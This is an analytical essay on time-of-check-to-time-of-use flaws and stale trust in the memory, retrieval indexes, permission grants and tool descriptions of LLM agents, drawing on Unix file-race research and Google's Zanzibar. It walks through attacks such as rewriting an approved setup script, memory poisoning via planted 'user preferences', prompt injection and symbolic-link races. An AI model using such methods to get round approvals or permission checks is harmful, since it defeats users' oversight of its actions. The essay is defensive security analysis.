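# Time-of-check to time-of-use flaws and stale trust in the memory and permissions of LLM agents

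## What an agent stores and later relies on

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and carries them out through outside functions, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. Many of these actions depend on something a person or program settled earlier, such as a fact the agent saved last month, a document somebody indexed, a permission the user gave or the description of a tool. A security problem arises when the agent keeps relying on an earlier decision after the thing it was about has changed, or when the agent assumes a check that nobody made.

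Suppose a user asks an agent to install a software project. The agent reads the project's setup script, finds nothing alarming, and asks for permission to run `sh ./setup.sh`. The user agrees, but another process rewrites the file before the command starts. The text of the command is unchanged, but it now runs a script the agent hasn't read. The path `./setup.sh` is a name, and its binding (the object the name refers to at a given moment) changed after the approval.

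GitLab's *CVE-2026-32921* (2026) describes this weakness in OpenClaw, an agent program that can run commands on a computer. In versions before 2026.3.8, an approval covered the words of the command but not the contents of the script, so the script could change after approval. GitLab classes the weakness partly as a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, a category from operating-system security in which a system checks a condition, the condition changes, and the system acts as if the check still held. The window is the time between the check and the action that relies on it.

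The repair took several attempts. The first fix, on 7 March 2026, tied approvals to file contents for shell scripts and a few other kinds of script. A day later the maintainers noticed that scripts run through Bun and Deno, two programs for executing JavaScript, were still not covered, and they shipped a fix on 9 March. On 13 March GitLab's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026) described the same gap for more script runners. The principle is simple (keep a snapshot of the script at approval and refuse to run it if it has changed), but someone has to recognise every form of command that leads to a file.

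### The agent loop and the context window

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a few facts about the environment such as the current folder, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message to the user or a tool call (a request to an outside function). The program runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating these steps until the model returns a final message. One user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

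Each new prompt begins with the previous one, unaltered. A file that the agent read at step 3 is therefore still in the prompt at step 40, exactly as it was when the agent read it. In the basic loop, a newer version enters the prompt only if the model requests the file again.

The length of a prompt is limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments in which it processes text) that it can handle in one query, including both input and output. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the accumulated material with a shorter version and continuing from that. The agent then relies on a condensed version of what it read, which was already only a copy of the file.

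Every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins with a fresh context window. This protects an agent that keeps nothing else between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the designer of such an agent need only check whether the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. Those checks are no longer enough once the agent carries anything over. A stored preference can fix the arguments of a tool call, and a saved credential can open an account long after the user meant it to lapse. The paper describes the authority and freshness of such records as "rarely re-examined". It counts permissions as stored state alongside memories, which is sensible because either can determine what the agent does next. Stale trust is reliance on the stored result of an earlier check after the facts or permissions behind it may have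 changed.

### Long-term memory

Long-term memory is information that an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment, such as a preference or a company policy. Experience memory records what the agent did on earlier tasks and how they turned out. Procedural memory stores sequences of steps that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the more damaging target because a procedure directly controls what the agent does.

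One definition of a memory system is a triple, M = (S, W, R). S is the store, W is a write function that uses the contents of the context window to update the store, and R is a retrieval function that takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries. As defined, neither function has a separate input for where an entry came from or whether it is still true.

An agent sometimes saves a memory because it is explicitly instructed to. Often the model decides what to save, under a standing instruction to keep whatever seems relevant, while compacting a long conversation, or because a task it has just completed looks worth turning into a reusable procedure. Dash and colleagues note that there is typically no validation between the decision to save and the save itself. The only check on a memory is therefore usually the model's own judgement at the time of writing, and later sessions retrieve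 the entry without verifying its origin.

Claude Code stores instructions that the user writes and notes that the agent writes for itself, and it loads both at the start of every conversation. Anthropic warns that the model treats them as context, not as enforced configuration. A line in memory that forbids an action may well influence the model, but it does not block the action.

### Retrieval indexes

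A retrieval index is a searchable copy of documents from which a program fetches passages into the model's input. To build one, a program splits each document into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts a question the same way and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Closeness is commonly measured by cosine similarity, q · p / (|q| |p|), where q and p are the embeddings of the question and the passage. The model receives the copied passage, and the original may have changed since it was copied.

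The copy can include permissions too. Azure AI Search, a search service that companies use to build such indexes, filters the results of every query according to who is asking. But as Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* explains, the filter depends on permission data that the index took in when it ingested the documents. If the index was built from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, a user who has lost access to a document may still see its content until the next ingestion run (Microsoft, 2026). tianpan.co's *Your Embeddings Don't Know the Contractor Was Off-Boarded* (2026) calls the index "a permission cache", which is a fair description of any index that stores access rights this way.

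### Grants

A grant is a stored record of an approval that lets the agent take later actions without asking again. It usually starts with an approval prompt. In Anthropic's example for Claude Code, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command, `npm test`. The user can allow the command once, allow it and stop further prompts for commands of that form, switch to a mode in which an automatic classifier reviews actions instead of the user, or refuse.

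When a user gives a command standing approval, Claude Code saves an allow rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. Approval to modify files lasts only until the session ends. Users can also write their own rules to allow an action without a prompt, require a prompt every time, or forbid the action. Claude Code checks each call against the rules that forbid, then those that require a prompt, then those that allow, and applies the first match. The model plays no part in this check, so text that misleads the model cannot change the result for a given call.

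With a standing grant, a person decides once, and the program compares every call against the saved approval. In both agent programs that Hossen (2026) examined in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, standing approvals for commands match the command's text and ignore file contents. A rule permitting `npm test` therefore permits whatever the project's test script contains on the day it runs. A saved approval can also remain in force after the situation that justified it has ended, even if no file changes.

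### Tool descriptions

The fourth store holds information about tools. Many agents obtain it over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling outside tools. A server offers the tools, such as one that queries a database, and a client inside the agent program requests the list. The MCP specification gives each entry a name, a description in ordinary language, a formal definition of the inputs the tool accepts, and optionally annotations about how it behaves. The agent program puts these entries into the prompt, and the model uses them to decide which tool to call and with what inputs, so a tool's description influences the model's behavior as well as documenting the tool.

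Someone must first decide to connect the server. The specification then recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients show the inputs before sending them and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification also allows the list of tools to change, but none of these recommendations covers what happens to a user's earlier approval when a tool's description changes.

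A client learns of changes in two ways. A server may send a notice, if the client keeps a channel open to receive it. Or the client may simply ask again after a while. The second way matters more since the revision of 28 July 2026, in which Model Context Protocol (2026) retired the opening handshake and the session, so that each request now travels on its own. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, designed the timer for it. The server attaches a time to live to the list, and the client considers its copy fresh as long as

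now < time of receipt + time to live.

A value of 300,000 milliseconds lets the client use the same tool list for five minutes without fetching it again. McCaffrey calls the value "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee". The server may change its tools before the time is up, and a client may keep using the expired list if it fails to fetch a new one.

### Why programs seldom check again

Some of the reasons are speed and cost. A model provider can reuse the computation from an earlier query only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text. Bolin explains that this reuse makes the computation needed to query the model grow linearly over a conversation instead of quadratically. Changing the available tools partway through breaks the match, so an agent that acts promptly on a notice of changed tools in a long conversation can cause a lot of extra computation. McCaffrey argues for the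 timer partly because it avoids unnecessary fetching, and partly because many clients and servers have trouble maintaining the long-lived connections that notices need. Copying permissions into a search index similarly lets the search service answer a query without checking every passage against the source system.

A task that runs overnight stops at the first approval prompt and waits until someone responds. Snowflake's documentation page *Permission modes* treats this delay as the safer outcome, but suggests avoiding it by running a new task once by hand and approving the tools it needs, so that future runs proceed without prompts. *Stop asking me* (2026), a guide to configuring Claude Code for "uninterrupted flow", offers ready-made templates for the same purpose. Users who skip prompts this way are not necessarily careless. A user who approves the fortieth prompt of the afternoon without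 reading it is not checking anything, and a program that asks more often may get less scrutiny per question.

Even an agent with ample resources to recheck its memory needs something to check each saved fact against. Dash and colleagues find that current systems lack a robust way to track a memory entry's provenance, the record of where it came from.

### Prompt injection and attack success rate

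An attacker can often influence an agent through text it reads, such as a web page, an email, or the output of a tool. Prompt injection is text in this material that causes the model to follow the attacker's instructions. It works because, as Dash and colleagues write in their analysis of model weaknesses, an LLM processes all its input as one sequence of tokens, with no structural separation between instructions and data. Agent programs label parts of the prompt by role. In Codex, for example, text from the system or the developer takes priority over text from the user. But the labels only indicate how much weight the model should give each part, and the model can get this wrong.

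Ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the context window. Memory poisoning, in which an agent is made to save false or harmful content that influences later sessions, requires only one successful write. The script attack requires neither, because someone who rewrites the file after approval does not have to mislead the model. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not stop it.

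Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal was reached, but studies can define that goal differently. Dash and colleagues count a memory poisoning attack as successful if the store afterwards contains the attacker's target instruction or a paraphrase of it. The attack causes harm only if a later session retrieves the entry and acts on it. If an agent saves a false entry in 40 of 100 trials and later acts on it in 10 of those 40, one study could correctly report a success rate of 40% and another 10%. Rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies define success the same way and test matching agents, models and tasks.

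*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on coding agents, uses the phrase "checked once, trusted forever" for packaged skills whose signature a program checks at installation and never again. The phrase broadly fits the other stores too, although a client that refetches its tool list every five minutes does check again, and some memories were never checked at all. Relying on an old check, or on none, is dangerous only if an attacker can change or plant the stored item and an action depends on it. Checking again may not remove the danger, because a file can change after the second check, and a memory that was false from the start will match its stored copy every time. For each store, the questions are therefore whether relying on an earlier check gives an attacker an opening and whether checking again closes it.

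## The time-of-check flaw in operating systems and access control

Operating-system researchers studied both questions decades ago, using a case that takes only two lines of a Unix program. A Unix program normally runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, but some programs need more. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a print program that has to write to a queue ordinary users cannot access. The program is therefore setuid, meaning it runs with the permissions of its owner. If the owner is root, the account that can read and change every file, the program can also open files that the user has no right to see, so a user could have it print the system's password file.

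Unix gained a function for this situation in 1979. A program passes a path to access(), and the kernel (the core of the operating system) reports whether the person who started the program could use the file at that path. If so, the program calls open() on the same path, and open() uses the program's own, wider permissions. An attacker can get past the check in this way:

1. The attacker creates a symbolic link, a small file that holds another path and that the kernel follows automatically. The link points to a harmless file that the attacker may read. The attacker then asks the program to print whatever is at the link's path.
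2. The program calls access(). The kernel follows the link to the harmless file and reports that the user may read it.
3. Before the program makes its next call, the attacker redirects the link to the password file.
4. The program calls open() with the same path as before. The kernel follows the link again, arrives at the password file and opens it, because root may open anything.

Both calls worked correctly, but the path referred to a different file by the second call. Borisov and colleagues point out that the result of access() describes the file system at some recent moment and gives no information about its state at the next operation.

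The general flaw is older than the access() function. In *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Dean and Hu (2004) cite a 1974 article on an IBM operating system as a source for it. They could not find the first description of the access() case, though Dean remembered it as folklore in the late 1980s. A 1993 security advisory documented it in xterm, a terminal program. By 2004, the manual pages of Apple's and FreeBSD's systems warned that access() "is a potential security hole and should never be used".

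### What the flaw requires

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, call these cases binding flaws and identify two conditions an attacker needs. The program must leave an interval between two operations, where the second relies on what the first established and the name they use can come to refer to something else. The environment must include someone who can change what the name refers to during that interval. These conditions can be divided into three requirements: a check and a use that are separate steps, a reference whose binding can change, and someone able to change it between the two steps. A designer can remove the flaw by removing any one of them.

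Unix programs can refer to a file by its path or by a file descriptor. For every call that uses a path, such as `/home/ana/report.txt`, the kernel starts at the top of the file system and looks up each directory again. A file descriptor is a number returned by open() that refers directly to the opened file, and another process cannot redirect it. Two calls are therefore open to the flaw if both use a path, but not if both use a descriptor. They are also safe if the first uses a path to open the file and the second uses the descriptor it returned.

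Whether anyone can rebind a path depends on every directory along it. Bishop and Dilger write w(I, x) for the statement that an untrusted user can change the binding of x during the interval I, and prove that

w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f),

where the d's are directories, f is the file, and ∨ means "or". One weak directory is enough. Suppose an administrator carefully protects `/srv/shared/reports/today.txt` but lets everyone write to `/srv/shared`. An attacker can then replace the whole `reports` directory without touching the protected file. (On some systems a directory setting prevents this by letting only an item's owner remove it.) The same program can thus be safe on one machine and vulnerable on another.

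To see how common the first half of the problem was, Bishop and Dilger wrote a tool that searched source code for pairs of calls using the same path. They ran it on version 8.6.10 of sendmail, a mail delivery program with a long record of security holes. The tool reported 24 suspicious pairs, and after reading the code they judged 5 to be real flaws. In one of the five, sendmail looked up the permissions of a mail file, delivered a message into it, and then set the permissions again by path. An attacker who swapped the file in between could make sendmail apply an ordinary mail file's permissions to the protected file of hashed passwords, letting everyone read it. This flaw involved no access check, only information about one file being applied to another.

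The tool missed any case where a program used two different names for the same path. Better engineering would not have made it perfect, since Bishop and Dilger show that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it contains an exploitable flaw of this kind.

### Checking many times

Dean and Hu proved that repeating the check cannot guarantee safety under three assumptions: the program can check permission only through the path, no single call both checks the file and returns a fixed reference to it, and the attacker can always make each change in time. However many checks the program makes, and however it mixes them with other calls, the attacker can put a permitted file in place just before each check and put the forbidden file back just after it. Every check then finds the permitted file, while all the other calls find the same forbidden file, so comparing the results of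 those other calls reveals no inconsistency. The proof also applies to any other system that cannot check something and obtain a fixed reference to it in one step.

Some of Dean and Hu's measurements made the third assumption look too pessimistic. On single-processor machines running at 500 MHz, their attack on the plain access() and open() pair succeeded 14 times in a million attempts under FreeBSD and once in 1.5 million under Linux. On a Sun workstation from the early 1990s, it succeeded 1,316 times in a million. They reasoned that an operating system lets a process run for tens of milliseconds before switching to another, so a faster processor is more likely to finish both calls within one turn. That protection disappears when the attacker's program can run at the same time on a second processor, and on a two-processor machine the attack succeeded 117,573 times in a million.

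Their defence makes the attacker win many races in a row. The program calls access() and open() once, then repeats the pair k more times, each time confirming that open() has reached the same file as before. With k = 1 the sequence is access, open, access, open. The attacker must show the permitted file to each access() and the forbidden one to each open(), which means a well-timed switch in each of the three gaps. In general there are 2k + 1 gaps. If p is the chance of winning one race, and the races are independent, the attacker's chance of success is approximately

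p^(2k+1).

For p = 0.1, the plain pair fails one time in ten. One extra round reduces this to one in a thousand, and the k = 7 that Dean and Hu suggested requires an attacker to win fifteen times, with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Their own two-processor rate of about 0.118 gives roughly 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, a little worse than the figure they quote. Even so, at ten hours per million attempts, about as fast as their attacks ran, an attacker would still need some 100,000 years on one machine to expect a success.

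Dean and Hu never saw an attack succeed against even one extra round, so to test the formula they made the races easier to win by inserting short pauses of random length into the program under attack. In 100,000 attempts on Linux, the attacker then won 99,992 times with no extra rounds, 43,479 times with one, 16,479 with two, and 550 with five. Each round cut the successes by more than half, as the multiplication predicts. But when the pauses had a fixed length, the attacker could synchronize with the program and won almost every time, even for moderately large k. Dean and Hu recommended random delays to prevent this.

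### Why the defence failed

Borisov and colleagues broke the scheme within a year. Dean and Hu had measured an attacker who waited for the operating system to interrupt the program at the right moment, but the new attack forced the interruptions. The attacker chose a path for the program to look up that led through many nested directories and links. On Linux, a single path could take the kernel through more than 80,000 directories. If one of them is missing from memory, the kernel has to fetch it from disk, and the program sleeps while the attacker's program runs. Unix also records when a link was last followed, so the attacker could check that record to see when a call had begun and keep the two programs in step despite the random delays.

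They attacked each system 100 times at each setting:

| Extra rounds (k) | Races to win | Predicted success for p = 0.1 | Linux | Solaris | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 98 | 100 | 92 |
| 100 | 201 | 10⁻²⁰¹ | 22 | 83 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 10⁻²⁰⁰¹ | 83 | not tested | not tested |

(Linux did worse at 100 rounds than at 1,000 because the attackers used much larger mazes for the longer test.)

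The prediction fails because the same preparation decided every race, so an attacker who could win one could win the rest. Even in the weakest result, the attacker won all 201 races in 22 of 100 attempts, which implies an average chance of better than 99% per race. Multiplying small probabilities gives a sound estimate for unrelated accidents, but an attacker's successes usually have a common cause.

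Borisov and colleagues then tried to repair the defence by having the program choose at random between access() and open() in each round. An attacker could still tell which call was in progress from information that the operating system publishes about running processes. At k = 100, the attack succeeded in between 19 and 88 of 100 trials, depending on the system. They did not test some optional hardening measures that Dean and Hu had recommended, such as raising the program's scheduling priority, but they doubted these would help.

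Wei and Pu later argued, in *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat*, that a second processor removes much of the uncertainty from these attacks, which people had treated as low-risk because success depended on lucky timing. Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) used a single attack to defeat another probabilistic defence, published in 2008, and a kernel detector that watched for races as they happened. They advise programmers to use provably secure methods.

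An attacker can therefore still exploit a narrower window, and its usual length is a poor guide to the risk because the attacker may be able to lengthen it. Unix programmers were defending windows of microseconds, but *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in agents that operate a web browser, the model's deliberation can hold the window open for seconds.

### Holding the object, or joining the check to the use

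The lasting remedies eliminate the race. One is to get a reference to the object early and use only that reference afterward. The sendmail developers fixed the permissions bug in version 8.7 with fchmod(), which changes a file's permissions through a descriptor. The change therefore applied to the file sendmail had opened, even if the path had since come to point to a different one.

The print program must also establish what its user may open. It can't do this by opening the file as root and inspecting the file's permissions through the descriptor, because a user's right to a file also depends on the directories leading to it, and the descriptor gives no information about those. Borisov and colleagues recommend a method that Dean and Hu had also described. The print program starts a second process, which permanently gives up its special permissions and tries to open the file as the ordinary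 user. If the kernel allows it, the second process passes the descriptor back to the print program. No separate check is needed, because the kernel decides on permission as it opens the file, and the program prints exactly the file that the kernel allowed.

These defenses take extra time. On Borisov and colleagues' Linux machine, the unsafe pair of calls took 3 microseconds and the second process took 135. Dean and Hu's repeated checks took 30 microseconds with k = 7 and 393 with k = 100, and were still insecure with k = 100. Both teams wanted the kernel to provide a faster solution, an option for open() that would apply the user's permissions instead of the program's and so combine the check and the use in one call.

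Programmers already had an operation that combined the check and the action when creating files. If a program checks that no file called `output.tmp` exists and then creates it in a separate step, somebody can trick the program by putting a link there between the two steps. With the right options, `open()` creates the file only if nothing has that name, and fails otherwise. Such an operation is called atomic, meaning that no other process can make a change partway through it.

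A file descriptor keeps a program on the same file, but the file's contents can still change. Bishop and Dilger note that an attacker who can alter the contents of a file that a program reads does not need to rebind the path. In the `setup.sh` example, an agent program that opened the script at approval and kept the descriptor would be safe against someone who put a different file at the path, but it would still run the wrong commands if someone edited the approved file in place. OpenClaw's fix checks the contents by comparing the script with a snapshot. But if a program compares the file and then launches it by path, an attacker could change or replace the file between the two steps. The safest course is to run the same copy that the user approved.

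### Old permission lists in distributed systems

Unlike the checks described so far, a check in a system spread over many computers can be out of date at the moment it takes place, because the computer performing it consults an old copy of the permissions. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google deals with this in the system of the same name, which stores and checks permissions for services including Drive, Photos and YouTube. At the time of the paper, Zanzibar answered more than 10 million queries per second and held more than two trillion permission records, copied to over 30 locations around the world. A change made in one location takes time to reach the others.

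Google's engineers were concerned about the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from a document's access control list, which records who may do what with the document. She then asks Charlie to add new text. If Bob opens the document and the nearest server checks a list from before his removal, he sees text that Alice meant to keep from him. Bob doesn't have to win a race or even know that he has been removed.

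In a variant with two permission changes, Alice removes Bob's access to a folder, and Charlie then moves a document into the folder, whose permissions it inherits. A server that received the move before the removal would let Bob access the document.

Using the latest permissions for every check would solve the problem, but each check would have to wait for distant data centres and would fail when they were unreachable. Zanzibar instead ensures that each check uses permissions recent enough for the content in question. It relies on Spanner, a Google database that gives every change a timestamp. If one change led to another, the earlier one always has the lower timestamp, even if the people who made them coordinated by telephone. A snapshot of the permissions at time T includes every change up to T and none after it. In the folder example, any snapshot that includes Charlie's move therefore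 also includes Bob's earlier removal, and in any snapshot from before the move, the document has not yet inherited the folder's permissions.

For the document, Zanzibar adds a consistency token, which Pang and colleagues call a zookie. When Charlie is about to save the new text, the document service sends a permission check to Zanzibar, which uses the latest permissions. If Zanzibar approves the save, it returns a token that encodes the current time. The service stores the token with the new text in one atomic write. When someone later tries to read that version, the service sends the token with the permission check, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as the token.

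Suppose Alice removes Bob's access at time 100 and Charlie saves new text at time 105. The server nearest Bob has permission data only up to time 98, when Bob still had access. The token for the new text carries the time 105, so the server can't rely on its copy and must obtain data from time 105 or later, which includes Bob's removal.

The rule adds little delay because most content is not new. If somebody last edited a document yesterday, permissions from an hour ago are recent enough to satisfy its token. Pang and colleagues report that checks with tokens more than ten seconds old outnumber checks with newer tokens by about a hundred to one. Servers can usually answer checks with older tokens from data in their own region, in a median time of around 3 milliseconds.

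The token only guarantees that a check uses permissions at least as recent as a given version of the content. If Alice removes Bob and nobody edits the document afterwards, the document's token is older than the removal. A server may then still use the old list for a short time and let Bob open the document. Google's engineers can accept this because Bob could have read the same text before. It would be a poor rule for sending payments, where Bob must still have permission at the time he pays. For such cases, a service can use the token that Zanzibar returns when it records the removal and require later checks to be at least that recent.

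Zanzibar also depends on the services that use it to handle its tokens correctly. A service that checked permission with the token for one version of a document and then displayed a newer version would reintroduce the time-of-check flaw.

### Confused deputies and replayed requests

Before Unix had access(), the print program had a different weakness, the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, which held both its statistics and the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it with debugging output.

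The billing file did not change between a check and a use, and the attack would have worked with no gap between them. GNU's *confused deputy* traces the problem to the separation of designation from authorization. The user chose the file, but the permission to write to it came from the compiler. The flaw is that the program uses the wrong party's permission, whereas in a time-of-check flaw it relies on a permission that was established earlier and may no longer hold.

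People confuse the time-of-check flaw with the confused deputy problem partly because a cure for one can cause the other. Borisov and colleagues observe that Unix introduced access() to solve the confused deputy problem in setuid programs. The call solved that problem but created the race. Descriptors solve both. *The Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture, applies them to Hardy's compiler by having the program that launches the compiler open the debugging file with its own limited permissions and pass on the descriptor. A user who can't open the billing file can't pass it to the compiler, and nobody can redirect the descriptor afterwards.

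A replay attack reuses an approval that was genuine and is still accurate. Suppose a customer signs an order to pay a shop £100, and someone who has copied the order sends it to the bank again. The signature is valid, the shop's account is the same, and the customer may still have enough money, so the bank could recheck all of these before paying and find nothing wrong. To catch the replay, the bank needs a record that it has already carried out the order. Usually each order contains a unique number, and the bank refuses any order whose number has appeared before. Orders often also have an expiry date, so that the bank doesn't have to keep the numbers forever.

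A replay defence can contain a time-of-check flaw. If two copies of the order arrive together, and the bank's computers look up the number for both before recording it for either, both payments go through. To prevent this, the bank has to look up and record the number in one atomic step.

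## Which failures of stored trust are time-of-check flaws

A replayed payment order does harm even though none of its details have changed. Stored trust can fail in several ways, and only some of them are time-of-check flaws. Four failures are worth separating:

1. A checked fact changed. Someone established a fact, such as what a file contained, and it was no longer true when the agent acted.
2. Someone withdrew permission. The facts stayed the same, but the agent no longer had permission to act.
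3. The approval never covered the action. Nothing changed, but the agent did something the user had not agreed to.
4. Nobody ever checked. Content gained trust simply because the agent had stored it.

One way to tell time-of-check flaws from other failures of stored trust is to imagine that the agent carries out its final action at the moment it receives approval or saves a memory. A changed fact or a withdrawn permission would then do no harm, because there would be no time for the change. An action outside the scope of the approval would still be outside it, and a false claim would still be false, so those failures are not time-of-check flaws.

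Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, expresses a similar idea in symbols. Let J be a justification (an approval together with the facts it depends on), σ the state of the world and a the exact action. Authority has diverged if, for some J,

Valid(J, σ₀, a₀) ∧ ¬Valid(J, σ₁, a₁),

where 0 marks the moment the agent prepared its request, 1 marks the moment the action took effect, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Divergence does no harm if another valid approval still covers the action. And an action that never had a valid justification doesn't meet the condition, though it is unauthorised all the same.

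### Hard cases

The `setup.sh` case is a time-of-check flaw because the script changed after the agent read it. Had the command run at once, it would have run the version the agent had read. The user agreed to run that version, but OpenClaw recorded only the command's text, which never changed. Someone could object that the approval therefore never covered the script's contents, but the classification should follow what the user agreed to, not OpenClaw's incomplete record of it.

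Revoking a permission can leave the file it covers unchanged. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent prepares to deploy software, and the owner then revokes the only approval. The software, its destination and its specification all stay the same, so a service that checks only whether these have changed will still deploy it. Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically, had a real fault of this kind that let people rebuild a job after the approval for its script had been revoked. When Santos-Grueiro ran the vendor's test, the repaired version blocked the rebuild.

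Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, produced the reverse case in a coding agent with several sessions open at once. One session queued a change to a file for approval, and another session changed the same file before the queued change went ahead. The program confirmed that the requester, path, operation and permission version were still valid, but it did not check the file's current revision, so it overwrote the newer work. In the deployment, the permission was no longer valid but the file had not changed. A program that checks for only one of these problems will miss the other. *Matoi* (2026), which deals with reusing the results of earlier authorization checks, adds that matching values do not restore a budget that an agent has already spent.

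Now suppose that a user approves a change to support ticket 42 and the agent changes ticket 99. When the agent acts, the approval is still in force and neither ticket has changed. If the agent first prepared a request for ticket 42 and then sent one for ticket 99, Santos-Grueiro's formula gives a divergence, because a₀ and a₁ differ. But changing ticket 99 would be just as wrong with no time between the check and the use, because the approval never covered it. This second result is more useful for choosing a remedy, since a program has to compare the request with the approval to find the mistake, and rereading the approval and both tickets would not reveal it.

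Attackers can also phrase planted text as a statement of what the user prefers, as Dash and colleagues note. For example, a travel site might claim that the user likes to book through that site, and the agent might save the claim as a preference. Acting on it would be wrong even if nothing had changed since it was saved, because nobody checked the claim with the user.

A true memory can also become false without any attacker. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested agents on a case where an organisation had let a single reviewer approve a software deployment, then replaced that policy with a stricter one. Some memory systems mark the old policy as invalid but keep it, and an agent may still retrieve it and act on it. The memory was correct when it was stored and became false later, so this is a case of a changed fact (or of a withdrawn permission, if the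 policy is seen as granting one).

This is less clearly a security flaw. MITRE's *CWE-367*, the entry for TOCTOU flaws in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, says the weakness can matter for security when an attacker can influence the resource between the check and the use. That condition fits the symbolic-link attack, but it is too strict for old permissions, because in Google's "new enemy" example Bob gains access without influencing anything.

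Failures of standing approvals are the hardest to classify. Suppose a user allows `npm test` in a familiar project, and the agent program still applies that approval when the agent later works in a folder that an attacker controls. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, write that such a failure "echoes the structure" of a TOCTOU flaw. One could reasonably say either that the surroundings changed after the approval or that the user never agreed to run a stranger's test script. The answer depends on what the user understood the approval to cover, and there may be no definite answer if the prompt didn't specify this.

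### The narrow view and the wide view

MITRE and *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the first study of time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws in LLM agents, both define the flaw by a change of state between the check and the use. Under this narrow definition, the only failures of stored trust that count are changed facts and withdrawn permissions. Neither definition mentions permissions, but a recorded permission is also state that a program checks and that can change. Santos-Grueiro explicitly counts acting after an approval is lost as a TOCTOU flaw.

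The best argument for the narrow view is that engineers can then tell from the name what to repair. File descriptors, atomic operations and Zanzibar's tokens all ensure that a correct check still applies when the program acts. They can't help if there was never a correct result. An agent could save a false preference and act on it in a single atomic step, and still do what the attacker wanted. MITRE also warns against forcing vulnerabilities into categories that don't fit.

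On the wide view, saving a memory is an implicit check, so memory poisoning is also a time-of-check flaw. Dash and colleagues model the choice of what to save as a function that takes the contents of the context window and returns 1 (save) or 0 (don't save), and in later sessions the agent treats whatever passed as trusted knowledge. Ding and colleagues describe validation as a stage of writing to memory that most systems leave implicit. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a malicious document that says Alice has temporary administrator rights to every database. The agent stores the statement and later gives Alice access because of it. Someone who examined only the later request might see nothing unusual.

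In a stronger form of this argument, something relevant does change. When an agent reads a web page, the program can label the text as coming from outside. Once the agent has summarised the page in a note, a claim from the page can come back as the agent's own, with more authority than before, though it is no truer. Louck (2026) calls this laundering in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*.

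This describes the attack well, but I don't think it makes the attack a TOCTOU flaw. The claim becomes trusted when the agent saves it, and a program that watched for changes between saving and use would find none. The agent usually decides what to save by whether it seems relevant or important, not whether it is true, so that decision should not be treated as a check. The claim that Alice had administrator rights was already false when the agent stored it, and the document had no authority to grant them.

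The narrow definition is therefore better. It still applies to some attacks on memory. For example, if an attacker edits a supplier's stored address after the user has confirmed it, a checked fact has changed.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* classifies these failures differently. One of its root causes, authorization that a program checks once and trusts forever, covers TOCTOU flaws, lingering permissions and poisoned tool descriptions (descriptions that contain malicious instructions). Poisoned descriptions fit this group awkwardly. In a test of seven MCP clients that the review reports, most did no static validation of tool descriptions, so those clients had no first check to go stale. A poisoned description belongs with changed facts only if the tool turned malicious after approval. If the tool was malicious from the start, the description belongs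 with unchecked content.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

Checking again at the moment of use can prevent errors caused by a changed fact or a withdrawn permission, if the program performs the check and the action as one step and checks the thing that changed. Zhang, Jing and colleagues tied each queued write to the file revision that the user had approved, which blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites in a controlled test. The same check would not have stopped the revoked deployment, because the software had not changed.

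Checking that an approval is still valid does not stop an action the approval never covered, because the approval can still be valid. The approval must state its scope precisely enough to exclude the wrong action, for example by specifying the ticket, arguments, folder and machine, and the program must compare the action with that scope. This comparison may happen at the moment of use, but it is a new check rather than a repeat of an old one.

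Unchecked content needs either a check when it enters memory or a record of where it came from. Louck's design labels each memory by the channel it arrived on, and a note that the agent derives from untrusted material inherits the untrusted label, however harmless the wording. An untrusted memory cannot determine a payment or another consequential action without confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's fresh approval of that exact action. The design depends on correct labels, so a compromised tool that the program trusts can still plant false memories labeled as trusted.

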